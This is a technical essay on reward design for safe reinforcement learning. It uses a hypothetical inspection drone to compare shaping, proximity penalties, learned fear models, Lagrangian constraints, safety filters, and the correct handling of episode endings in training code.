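Φ(s₀) does not depend on the policy, because the agent has not yet acted in s₀. If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this preserves the order of all policies, including imperfect ones.

Suppose the inspection drone's designer sets the potential to −20 near the wire and 0 everywhere else. Moving close to the wire then gives a shaping reward of −19.8, each further step near it gives 0.2, and backing away gives 20. Crashing also gives 20, because the potential returns to 0 when the flight ends. Once discounted, the later rewards exactly cancel the initial penalty, so a flight that starts at a safe distance gets a total of zero from shaping whether the drone crashes, retreats or never goes near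 the wire.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same oddity in a task where an agent must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode and brings a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The guarantee depends on this reward, even though it looks like a mistake. If the drone did not get its 20 back when it crashed, the shaping would contain a hidden crash penalty.

This kind of shaping therefore cannot fix the drone's reward. The break-even crash rate stays at 0.505% per step, and hovering by the wire still has the highest discounted value at both sites. Ng and colleagues also proved that rescaling the whole reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the environment.

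Shaping can speed up learning when the reward already ranks the right policy first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that it has the same effect as giving the agent different starting estimates of the value of each action. With a crash penalty of 9,901, a low potential near the wire would make an untrained drone tend to avoid the wire before its first crash. But those starting estimates are only a guess, and the drone still needs crashes to learn how dangerous the wire is.

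### The potential of a wreck

The guarantee fails if final states have different potentials. In an example from Grześ, the agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the two are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, does not solve the problem, because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials. Setting the potential of every final state to zero does solve it. Where the return is a plain sum of rewards up to a time limit, the state in which time runs out must also have zero potential.

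Suppose the designer instead gives a wrecked drone a potential of −K. The shaping reward on the crash step falls by γK and no later step offsets this, so the change is equivalent to a crash penalty of γK. By the earlier thresholds, the cautious policy then ranks first if K is above about 153 at the windy site and 4,951 at the calm one.

A designer can also add such a penalty by accident, especially when software learns the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned potential will not necessarily be zero in final states, so the designer has to set it to zero there explicitly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model that interprets images and text to help build a potential, and keeps improving that potential during training. The guarantee still holds as the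 potential changes, provided it stays at zero in final states. Otherwise, a potential that measures closeness to the goal could give a high score to a drone that crashed just short of the goal, and so reward the crash.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee by keeping final potentials non-zero so that agents learn faster. If final potentials were zero and the only reward were for reaching the goal, every failed episode would have the same return, however close the agent came. Keeping them non-zero may be sensible when failure means running out of time, but it is risky when failure means a crash.

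### Charging for closeness

A penalty for each step near the wire, with no later reward to offset it, does change the ranking. If the penalty is 0.6, the drone's reward for each close step falls from 1.5 to 0.9, below the 1 it gets at a distance. The cautious policy then ranks above staying close at every crash rate and for every gamma. Any proximity penalty above 0.5 has this effect, whereas the crash penalty needed to keep the drone away grows without limit as crashes become rarer. The drone also receives the proximity penalty on its first close step, so it can learn from it without crashing.

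The charge works by cancelling the bonus, and it does not depend on how dangerous the wire is. At the third site, crashes are so rare that the operator would want the drone to fly close to the wire, but the charge keeps it away. As a result, the operator loses about 400 over a 1,000-step flight.

Worse problems arise when the job requires getting close. Suppose that photographing a reported crack takes ten close steps and earns an extra 8. With the charge of 0.6 and no crash penalty, those ten steps reduce the drone's reward by 1 compared with flying at a distance, and the risk of crashing at the windy site reduces its expected reward by about 2 more. The extra 8 outweighs both reductions, so the drone goes in, even though the operator's expected loss from a crash is 200. Adding the charge to the penalty of 9,901 causes the opposite error at the calm site. There the photograph and the usual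 bonus are together worth 13 and the expected crash loss is 10, so the drone should go in. The charge subtracts another 6, so the drone leaves the crack unphotographed.

A better warning penalty would depend on the risk of a crash. If the drone has probability p of crashing on each close step, a crash penalty of C reduces its expected reward by pC per close step. Replacing the crash penalty with a penalty of pC on every close step therefore gives exactly the same ranking of policies, without the long wait for rare crashes. With C at 9,901, the warning penalty would be about 20 per step at the windy site, 1 at the calm one and 0.1 at the third. Unlike the crash penalty, it requires the designer to know p.

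The clearest recent test of a penalty for getting close to an obstacle comes from Hao, whose simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars it could not observe. The penalty began 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew with the square of the arm's intrusion into that zone, reaching 1.5 per step at contact. The full reward also discouraged passing over the top of the pillars. Hao trained 30 arms with each reward, using pillars 30 mm in radius, then tested them with thicker ones. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision.

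| Reward | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Without the closeness charge | 83.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Without the closeness charge or the height penalty | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |

With the full reward, the arms cleared the training pillars by 47.9 mm on average, compared with 9.6 mm when both safety terms were missing. The extra clearance made no significant difference to safe success at the training size, but it mattered once the pillars grew, because the arms could not detect the change and followed the same path as before. The clearance is fixed, so thick enough pillars would use it up.

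Hao's closeness penalty also applies inside the pillars, so it penalises collisions more heavily as well as near misses. The heavier collision penalty does not explain the result, because raising it from 0.2 to 5 per step with no closeness penalty left the average clearance at 9.9 mm, and even a penalty of 10 gave an unreliable margin. All 30 arms with the full reward still succeeded safely at least half the time with the thickest pillars.

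The penalty also sped up learning. The median arm had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 training steps, compared with about 127,500 without the safety terms. But paths became about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arms reached their goals 93.5% of the time instead of 99%. Most of the missed goals lay at the far edge of the target area. Because collisions did not end the episode, these experiments do not show how the penalty would interact with the reward lost in a terminal crash.

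*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) tested distance and time to collision separately. It trained simulated road users to create dangerous scenes for testing self-driving software, so it rewarded closeness instead of penalising it. With both terms in the reward, time to collision fell below three seconds in 10.04% of cases. The share dropped to 9.41% without the distance term and to 7.06% without the time-to-collision term. This suggests that time to collision is the stronger signal, as Abouelazm and colleagues argue, although the test favours that term because the outcome was also measured by time to collision.

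A penalty that is not potential-based does not always change the agent's final behaviour. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) compared training with and without a penalty for bad contact between a robot's fingers and the piano. The penalty made early learning faster, because without it the robot first wasted time forcing its fingers into the simulated keys. After about two million episodes, both versions scored the same and played with the fingertips.

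### Shaping hidden in driving rewards

A designer who adds warnings needs to know which parts of the reward measure the outcome and which only give guidance. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on self-driving and were confident that 13 of them shaped their rewards, while another two arguably did. They examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

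The guidance in these rewards is usually good advice, but it is easy to think of situations where following it would be dangerous:

- Several rewards penalise changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.
- One rewards steering straight ahead at all times, and another penalises having the turn signal on.
- CIRL deducts 100 for overlapping the opposite lane, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. If the deduction applies on every step, a one-second swerve into an empty lane costs ten times as much as the collision penalty it avoids.
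- One reward increases with distance from other vehicles and is highest when there are none within 20 metres, so a car can gain by staying out of traffic.

Rewarding an outcome that matters in itself can also conflict with safety. For example, a reward for saving fuel can discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that this differs from rewarding distance from other cars. If the reward weights fuel and collisions correctly, trading one against the other improves the result overall. Distance has no value of its own, so an agent can increase it while driving worse.

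It is not always clear whether a penalty for closeness is shaping or part of the true reward. A car that passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist frightens the cyclist, and an operator may reasonably count that as harm even without a collision. The penalty then belongs in the true reward, at a value the operator can defend. Otherwise, Knox and colleagues recommend defining the shaping separately and reporting returns both with and without it. Only three of the eight papers reported returns, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent crashes came from poor learning or from a reward that favoured them.

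### Learning to recognise danger

All these warnings require somebody to decide in advance what danger looks like. Lipton and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the fear model, to recognise it from past crashes. After each crash, the software labels the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and keeps the two groups in separate stores. The fear model learns from equal numbers of both, so the dangerous examples stay in its training even after crashes have become rare. It outputs a number F(s′) between 0 and 1 for each new state, and the agent's reward becomes

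r − λF(s′),

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the warning. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero, because large values then give more stable training.

They built a simple test called Adventure Seeker, in which a player moves up and down a hill and falls to its death if it goes past the top. The position runs from 0 to 1, each move covers about 0.01 with some random drift, and the reward equals the position. As with the drone, the reward is highest right beside the hazard. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to turn back in time, but later switched to always climbing and kept dying periodically. With a fear factor of 40 and the last five states before each fall labelled dangerous, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying old crashes to the DQN more often did not achieve this.

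The results depended heavily on how far back from the crash the labels reached. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, labelling only a few states gave mixed results. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to save it. Labelling the last 20 states worked much better.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, treating each lost life as a crash. The agents with fear scored higher in all three. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN never scored. In Seaquest, a game of shooting fish under water, they earned more points but lost lives about as often as the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may reward players for exchanging lives for points. If so, a fear factor of 0.5 was too small to discourage that exchange, just as a crash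 penalty can be too small to discourage crashes.

Their main theorem limits how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits dangerous states with probability at most ε, the loss in average reward per step is at most λε. This guarantee is useful when the best policy avoids danger. Under the drone's original reward, the top-ranked policy spends the whole flight in danger, so the theorem guarantees very little. The operator doesn't need a stronger guarantee here, because they want the drone to give up that reward.

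For the drone, the fear model would act as a penalty for flying close, but the size of the penalty would depend on the drone's past flights. Gusts are random, so a close state just before a crash looks the same as any other close state. If the drone had only ever flown close, both stores would contain identical states and the model would output about 0.5, although the true chance of a crash within five steps is only 1% at the windy site. As the drone became more cautious, the safe store would fill with distant states and the output for close ones would rise towards 1. The penalty would therefore grow from about λ/2 to nearly λ while the risk of flying close stayed the same. A designer could correct for the equal sampling, but would again have to estimate a small probability from rare crashes.

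A more recent approach takes its warnings from a vision-language model, which can recognise some dangers without having seen the agent crash. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared this approach with other methods, all trained without a collision penalty. Over three training runs, its cars had the fewest extreme collisions, although some other methods drove as far or completed more routes. The test shows that the warnings carried useful information about danger, but not that they could replace a collision penalty, because none of the methods had one.

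## Using constraints and safety filters instead of penalties

A crash penalty puts a price on crashing, and the operator has to work out what level of risk that price will produce. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the operator state the risk directly. The designer leaves crashes out of the reward and counts them in a second signal, the cost. For the inspection drone, the cost is 1 on the step when it crashes and 0 on every other step. The agent then has to

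maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. The drone can crash only once per flight, so its expected total cost is its chance of crashing.

### A limit for the drone

At the calm site, a drone that stays close to the wire for 1,000 steps crashes on 9.5% of flights. A limit of 0.1 crashes per flight allows this policy, which also earns more reward than the cautious one, with or without discounting. The constrained drone therefore hovers by the wire, just as the unconstrained one did. A limit of 0.05 would rule this policy out.

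Under the lower limit, the drone can still fly close for 512 of its 1,000 steps at the calm site, or for 25 at the windy one. It earns the most reward by flying close only at the end of the flight, when a crash loses the least future reward. At the calm site, this policy earns an average total reward of about 1,237, compared with 1,000 for the cautious policy. An operator who wants the drone to keep its distance throughout has to set the limit to zero.

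The operator therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but can express it in crashes per flight, which are easier to discuss than penalty points. Under a limit, unlike a penalty, the drone will take all the risk it is allowed for any gain, however small. Those 512 close steps earn a bonus of about 250, while an operator who considers a crash as bad as losing 10,000 steps of inspection would count a 5% chance of one as a loss of 500.

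It also matters whether the limit applies to the discounted cost or to the probability of a crash. Some definitions of risk, including the one Massiani and colleagues use, discount the cost the same way as the reward. With gamma at 0.99, the discounted cost of staying close at the calm site is only 0.0099, so the policy meets a limit of 0.05 even though it crashes on nearly one flight in ten. At the windy site, where 86.5% of close flights crash, the discounted cost is 0.167.

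### How the Lagrangian method finds a penalty

The most common way to enforce a limit is to turn it back into a penalty and let the software adjust the size. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for rewards that must stay above a threshold. For crashes, which must stay below one, the agent maximises

expected return − λ × (expected crashes − d).

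The multiplier λ is a crash penalty under another name, because the term λd is the same for every policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy with the current λ, which starts at zero.
2. Fly a batch of episodes and measure the average number of crashes.
3. Add η × (measured crashes − d) to λ, where η is a chosen step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
4. Go back to step 1.

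The penalty λ rises while the drone exceeds the limit and falls while the drone stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

Suppose the drone at the calm site can only stay close to the wire or keep its distance for a whole flight, with a limit of 0.05 crashes per flight, a step size of 1,000 and no discounting. The close policy exceeds the limit by 0.045, so λ rises by about 45 per round. The close policy also earns 427.5 more per flight than the cautious one and crashes 0.095 times more, so it ranks first until λ reaches 427.5 / 0.0952, or about 4,492, after about 100 rounds. The drone then keeps its distance and stops crashing, so λ falls by 50 and the drone returns to the wire.

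From then on it switches between a close policy and a cautious one, flying close in about 53% of rounds. Its crash rate averages the permitted 5%, but neither policy is what the operator asked for, because the close one exceeds the limit and the cautious one leaves the allowance unused.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, and the measurements are unbiased, then behaviour over the whole run meets the constraints and earns close to the best possible reward. But stopping the process at an arbitrary point may leave a poor policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training. A drone built this way would fly close after a series of safe flights and keep its distance for a while after a crash.

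Rare crashes add noise to the updates. In a batch of ten close flights at the calm site, there is a 37% chance that none crashes, and λ then falls even though the policy is breaking the limit. Recent papers on the method concentrate on such instability:

- *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a multiplier starting at zero stays there until the agent breaks the limit, and can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.
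- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the update as a feedback controller, like a thermostat, and adds a correction for disturbances to reduce the swings.
- *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. It warns that they can swing even more, and can penalise safe places that happen to lie near a hazard.

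The results of a Lagrangian method also depend on its settings. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the Lagrangian baseline has a cost limit of 25 per episode and a multiplier capped at 100. On one navigation task, a larger learning rate for the policy reduced its return to about zero. If an engineer used the same cap of 100 for the inspection drone, λ could never reach 4,492, and the drone would stay by the wire however long it trained.

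### Why a fixed penalty cannot produce a chosen risk

The Lagrangian method searches for a penalty. When the limit is zero, finding the right value once and keeping it can work, because Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes an agent avoid failure wherever it can. They also give a two-state example that shows why a fixed penalty does not work for other limits.

In the example, a safe action earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is, while a risky action earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected return and discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best permitted policy therefore takes the risky action one time in ten.

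With a penalty C for failing, the agent instead maximises

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1C).

The best choice is to take the risky action every time if C is below 10 and never to take it if C is above 10. At exactly 10 the bracket is zero, so every value of θ scores the same, even one that makes failure certain, and a learning algorithm could settle on any of them. The critical penalty is 10 whatever the risk limit, so the penalised reward does not reflect how much risk the operator wanted to allow. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks with a permitted risk above zero.

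The best policy under such a limit often chooses some actions at random. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), it needs to do this in no more states than there are constraints. A drone that must hold one distance for the whole flight could choose that distance at random before take-off, with a 53% chance of flying close. This would earn about 1,225 per flight and crash on 5% of flights. With a crash penalty of 4,492, this policy would be tied for best with always flying close and never flying close.

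Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same difficulty in a task with no crashes. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a state between them. The agent can solve the task by choosing at random between the two available moves at every step, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it learns to do so.

### The crash reward still matters under a constraint

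In *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) required an agent to survive with at least a chosen probability. They showed that the reward for crashing still affected which policy ranked first.

In Van Havermaet and colleagues' grid example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and the constraint allows it to crash on up to 90% of trips. Three routes satisfy this constraint, and they want the agent to take the shortest of these, which has a crash risk of 10%. The risks in the table follow from the returns they published.

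| Reward for crashing | Shortest route, 10% risk | Riskiest route, 87.5% risk | Safest route, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.8 | −3 | −8 |
| −10 | −4.8 | −11.75 | −8 |
| −100 | −13.8 | −90.5 | −8 |

Without a crash penalty, the riskiest route ranks first because crashing ends the losses early, while a penalty of 100 makes the agent take the long way round. Only the middle penalty produces the intended route, and choosing it requires already knowing which route that is.

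Their solution leaves the crash reward out of the estimates that the algorithm learns from, so that it maximises the return of trips that end without a crash. They tested it in a navigation task against constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each policy update to a small change predicted to satisfy the constraint. When they changed the crash reward from −500 to −5,000, CPO's policies began to avoid all risk and their routes got worse, while the new method performed equally well with both values.

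Van Havermaet and colleagues' method also removes the implicit penalty for crashing, so safety depends entirely on the limit. For the drone, the method would compare a return of 1,500 for a completed close flight with 1,000 for a cautious one. At the windy site, a limit of 0.9 would admit the close policy, and the method would choose it even though its average return is only 649 when crashes are included.

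### Constrained agents and recovery controllers

*SafeExplorer* compares constrained training with more direct protection from a separate recovery controller. This controller is trained beforehand to keep the robot standing, and it takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose. The main policy learns to imitate the recovery actions only when the recovery succeeds, and it does not learn from them as if it had chosen them itself.

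The comparison covers three simulated robots and ten training runs per method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, and PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable multiplier to it. Both constrained methods used a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The table gives total falls during training.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
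| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves in a plane, the constrained methods fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less reward, around 2,750 compared with 3,855. On the four-legged Ant, CPO fell as often as SafeExplorer but earned 1,153 compared with SafeExplorer's 2,698. On the Go1, CPO fell more than twice as often as plain PPO and earned about a tenth of the reward.

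Neither constrained method stayed within its limit on the two harder robots. The next table shows falls per episode near the end of training and adds results for SafeExplorer's policy with the recovery controller switched off.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the constrained methods | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.956 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.377 |
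| SafeExplorer, no recovery | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Setting a limit therefore does not guarantee that the trained agent will meet it. *SafeExplorer* attributes the failures to the constrained methods rather than to poor tuning. The experiments used matched settings, but only one implementation and one training budget per robot, so longer training might have helped.

The last row suggests that much of SafeExplorer's advantage comes from the recovery controller. Without it, the Go1 policy falls about as often as the one from PPO-Lagrangian. SafeExplorer treats the controller as a permanent part of the robot, which is a fair design, but training the controller also causes falls. If those falls count towards a single training run, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1. A poor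 controller can be worse than none, as on a two-legged walker, where weak ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO and stopped the robot from learning its task.

In a second experiment, the constrained methods had to limit the number of steps they spent outside the safe region instead of the number of falls. On Ant, both methods met this limit but fell at least nine times as often as SafeExplorer. Limiting a warning sign, such as time outside the safe region, therefore may not limit crashes.

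### Filters that block unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the agent takes it, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never fails, although engineers have often assumed that filters must reduce performance.

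Their safe set is the viability kernel, extended to random environments: some policy must be able to avoid failure whatever random events occur. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. The theorem has three parts:

- An agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it, however badly it has learned so far.
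- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter in place, if its usual conditions still hold, such as enough exploration.
- A policy that is nearly optimal with the filter is also nearly optimal among all policies that never fail.

The third part holds because a perfect filter passes on only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing among all actions with the filter is therefore equivalent to choosing among safe actions without it, so the best achievable value is the same. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change, and that the agent uses the same filter after training. The extended version, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), adds a proof that outside the safe set, no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure.

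Every close step carries some risk for the inspection drone, so a perfect filter would block all of them. The cautious policy would then rank first under the original rewards at any gamma, without a crash penalty. But the filter would also keep the drone away from the wire at the third site, where crashes are so rare that the operator wants close pictures. And if a freak gust could bring the drone down even at a safe distance, no state in the air would belong to the safe set, and the drone could never take off. A usable filter therefore has to tolerate some risk, and somebody still has to choose how much.

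Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. One filter uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can then stop safely. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward by driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

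The simulating filter had no safety violations in five training runs on either task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent whose only deterrent was that a violation ended the episode. The ordinary agent had the most violations on Circle, where the reward encourages speed near the wall, although they became rarer as it learned. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the other two, and on Circle the simulating filter gave clearly higher returns than any other method. CPO learned much more slowly, but its returns eventually caught up on Goal.

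These counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The fallback policy had already been trained for two million steps. The simulating filter also depends on an accurate simulator and on the car being safe once it stops, whereas a drone hovering beside a wire could still be hit by a gust.

### When the filter is imperfect

An over-cautious filter blocks some safe actions as well as unsafe ones, so the agent can learn only the best policy the filter allows. If a filter kept the inspection drone so far back that it earned 0.8 per step instead of 1, more training would not recover the missing 20%. Engineers often accept this compromise by replacing the true set of safe actions with a smaller, simpler one that a computer can check quickly.

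Even an accurate filter can make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose such a filter replaces any command to fly closer than five metres to the wire with a command to stay five metres away. Commands for four metres and for one metre then produce the same flight and the same reward. The agent's value estimates become flat across the unsafe commands, so they provide no gradient to move the policy back towards safe ones.

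The paper compares treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy. For one family of algorithms with random policies, the two produce identical updates. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of the four test tasks, and several runs with the built-in filter failed to converge. Adding a training signal that discourages large corrections fixed this, and the built-in version then performed as well or better, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

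For filters in the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. The designer must again choose the size of a penalty, but setting it too low is less dangerous because the filter still blocks the unsafe action. Even so, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* reports slightly lower returns with every such remedy for the random policies in its navigation task.

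A policy that has always been trained with a filter may also depend on it, as the ring-road car did when the simulator was overriding nearly all its commands. If the filter were removed after training, whatever actions the policy outputs would be carried out uncorrected.

A filter that misses some unsafe actions is more dangerous. If it let the drone fly close on 5% of steps at the windy site, a 1,000-step flight would include about 50 close steps and have a 9.5% chance of ending in a crash. Each close step also earns extra reward under the original reward function, so training would favour policies that find more of the filter's gaps. Adding the crash penalty of 9,901 would remove that incentive, because a close step at that site would gain 0.5 but lose 20 on average.

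## Making sure training counts the crash

A crash penalty of 9,901 ranks the inspection drone's policies as the operator wants. But the drone learns that ranking only if the training code correctly handles the last step of each flight, which many programs do in a single line of arithmetic.

### The target at a crash and at a time limit

Most algorithms learn a value function V, an estimate of the return from each state. After every step they move the estimate a little towards a target. If the drone earns r and moves from state s to state s′, the target for s is

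r + γV(s′).

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the algorithm uses one estimate to improve another. A crashed drone can't earn any more reward, so the target for a crash is only r. A drone that reaches the time limit could have kept flying, so its target is still r + γV(s′).

| How the step ends | Correct target | Value for the drone | Value if the code confuses the endings |
|---|---|---|---|
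| Time limit, at a safe distance | r + γV(s′) | 100 | 1 |
| Crash at the windy site, no penalty | r | 1.5 | About 125 |

If the code treats a crash as a time limit, it adds the network's estimate of the wreck's future reward. No step ever starts from the wreck, so no update corrects that estimate, and the network may well give the wreck the same value as any other state beside the wire, so that a crash loses no future reward. Repeated updates then raise the value of staying close to the wire to 1.5 / 0.01 = 150 at every site. Without a penalty, the cautious policy never ranks first, however high the crash rate. An explicit penalty still works, but it must be larger because a crash no longer loses future reward. It must exceed 250 at the windy site and 5,000 at the calm one, compared with 151 and 4,901 in correct code. The operator's 9,901 is enough for both.

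The opposite mistake is to treat reaching the time limit as a crash, which penalises flights that did not crash. Suppose the code does this with a 1,000-step limit and the drone's observations do not include the elapsed time. One update in every thousand then has a target of 1 instead of 100, and the value of the cautious policy settles at about 91. The close policy at the windy site seldom reaches the limit, so its value falls only from 125 to 122. Most of the false penalty therefore falls on the safe policy. With a 100-step limit, the cautious policy's value drops to about 50, and the implicit crash penalty also halves.

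*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), the standard work on the subject, explains why an agent needs the remaining time as an input when reaching the time limit really ends the task. Without that input, states that look identical receive conflicting targets, and the value estimate settles on an average that is wrong for all of them. If the limit is only there to restart training from varied states, the code should keep bootstrapping when the limit is reached.

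Pardo and colleagues tested both cases on a simulated one-legged hopper. When the hopper was given the remaining time as an input in 300-step episodes, it learned to gain distance by leaping forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would generally have fallen if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping at the time limit, hoppers trained on episodes of a few hundred steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

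*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes the same choice for a racing car. If reaching the finish line counts as termination, the car can cross it at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the car gives up some reward and drives as though the race continued.

Reda and colleagues found that bootstrapping at time limits improved the training of simulated walkers, particularly Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. This fits the drone example, in which the policy that survives longest loses most without bootstrapping.

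The mistake can also look like a problem with the size of the store of past experience. Pardo and colleagues repeated a grid experiment in which learning got much worse as the store grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

### What current libraries do

Now that Gymnasium reports the two endings separately, the Farama Foundation's documentation multiplies the next state's value by (1 − terminated), where "terminated" is 1 for a real end and 0 otherwise. Older code often used (1 − done), which removes the future value at time limits too. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the two endings correctly. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept treating both endings the same way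 without raising an error.

New code can still reintroduce the fault. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* includes a quick update for old programs that merges the two signals into one, as well as a better update that keeps them separate. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, did not handle timeouts properly for its on-policy algorithms (those that learn only from the current policy's experience) until a later release, so results from earlier versions may contain the error.

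Resets can cause errors even when the signals are correct. Some software runs many copies of an environment and restarts each one as soon as it finishes, so the "next state" it returns may be the first state of a new flight. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* explains that, in this mode, Gymnasium stores the old flight's last observation separately. Code that bootstraps at a time limit needs that observation.

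Errors can also occur one step before the end of an episode. In *PPO bug*, a thread on the forum of the Ray library, a user asked why a state's value seemed not to count when the next action ended the episode. The forum's automated assistant attributed this to a termination flag on the second-to-last step of an episode that the software had lengthened by one step. A fault like this could keep a crash penalty out of the estimates for earlier states even though the penalty appears in the reward log.

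The designer has to decide how to treat boundaries. The edge of the test field should be treated as a truncation if it is arbitrary, but if there is a road on the other side, leaving the field is a failure and its target should be r.

### The reward on the final step

At a crash the whole target is r, so it matters what the environment pays on that step. The appendix to *SafeExplorer* lists three different conventions for its three robots:

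| Robot | Reward on the step when it falls |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Includes an explicit penalty of 1 |
| Go1 | 0 |
| Ant | The usual survival bonus of 1, minus costs for effort and contact |

The HalfCheetah penalty and the rule that a fall ends the episode were both added for those experiments. The standard version of HalfCheetah never terminates. A difference of one or two points is negligible compared with returns in the thousands, but a designer who assumes that a fall gives zero reward would be wrong for two of the three robots.

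The inspection drone receives a reward for the step on which it crashes. This convention matters more when episodes are short. Removing that reward would lower the value of staying close at the windy site by only 0.25, but it would lower the value of the ten-step dash from 47.8 to 43.2.

Go1's reward has a more serious problem because its environment raises any negative total to zero, so a crash penalty subtracted before that adjustment would disappear. Clipping every reward to between −10 and 10 would similarly shrink the drone's penalty of 9,901 to about 10, and the drone would stay by the wire at both sites.

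### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a network called the discriminator instead of being written by hand. The discriminator compares the agent's behaviour with an expert's and estimates D, the probability that a given step came from the expert. Steps that look more like the expert's get a higher reward. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

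Both formulas can rank behaviour correctly at each step and still fail when episodes vary in length, because the usual code sets the future value to zero once an episode ends. As with hand-written rewards, positive values then encourage the agent to prolong the episode, and negative values encourage it to end the episode early.

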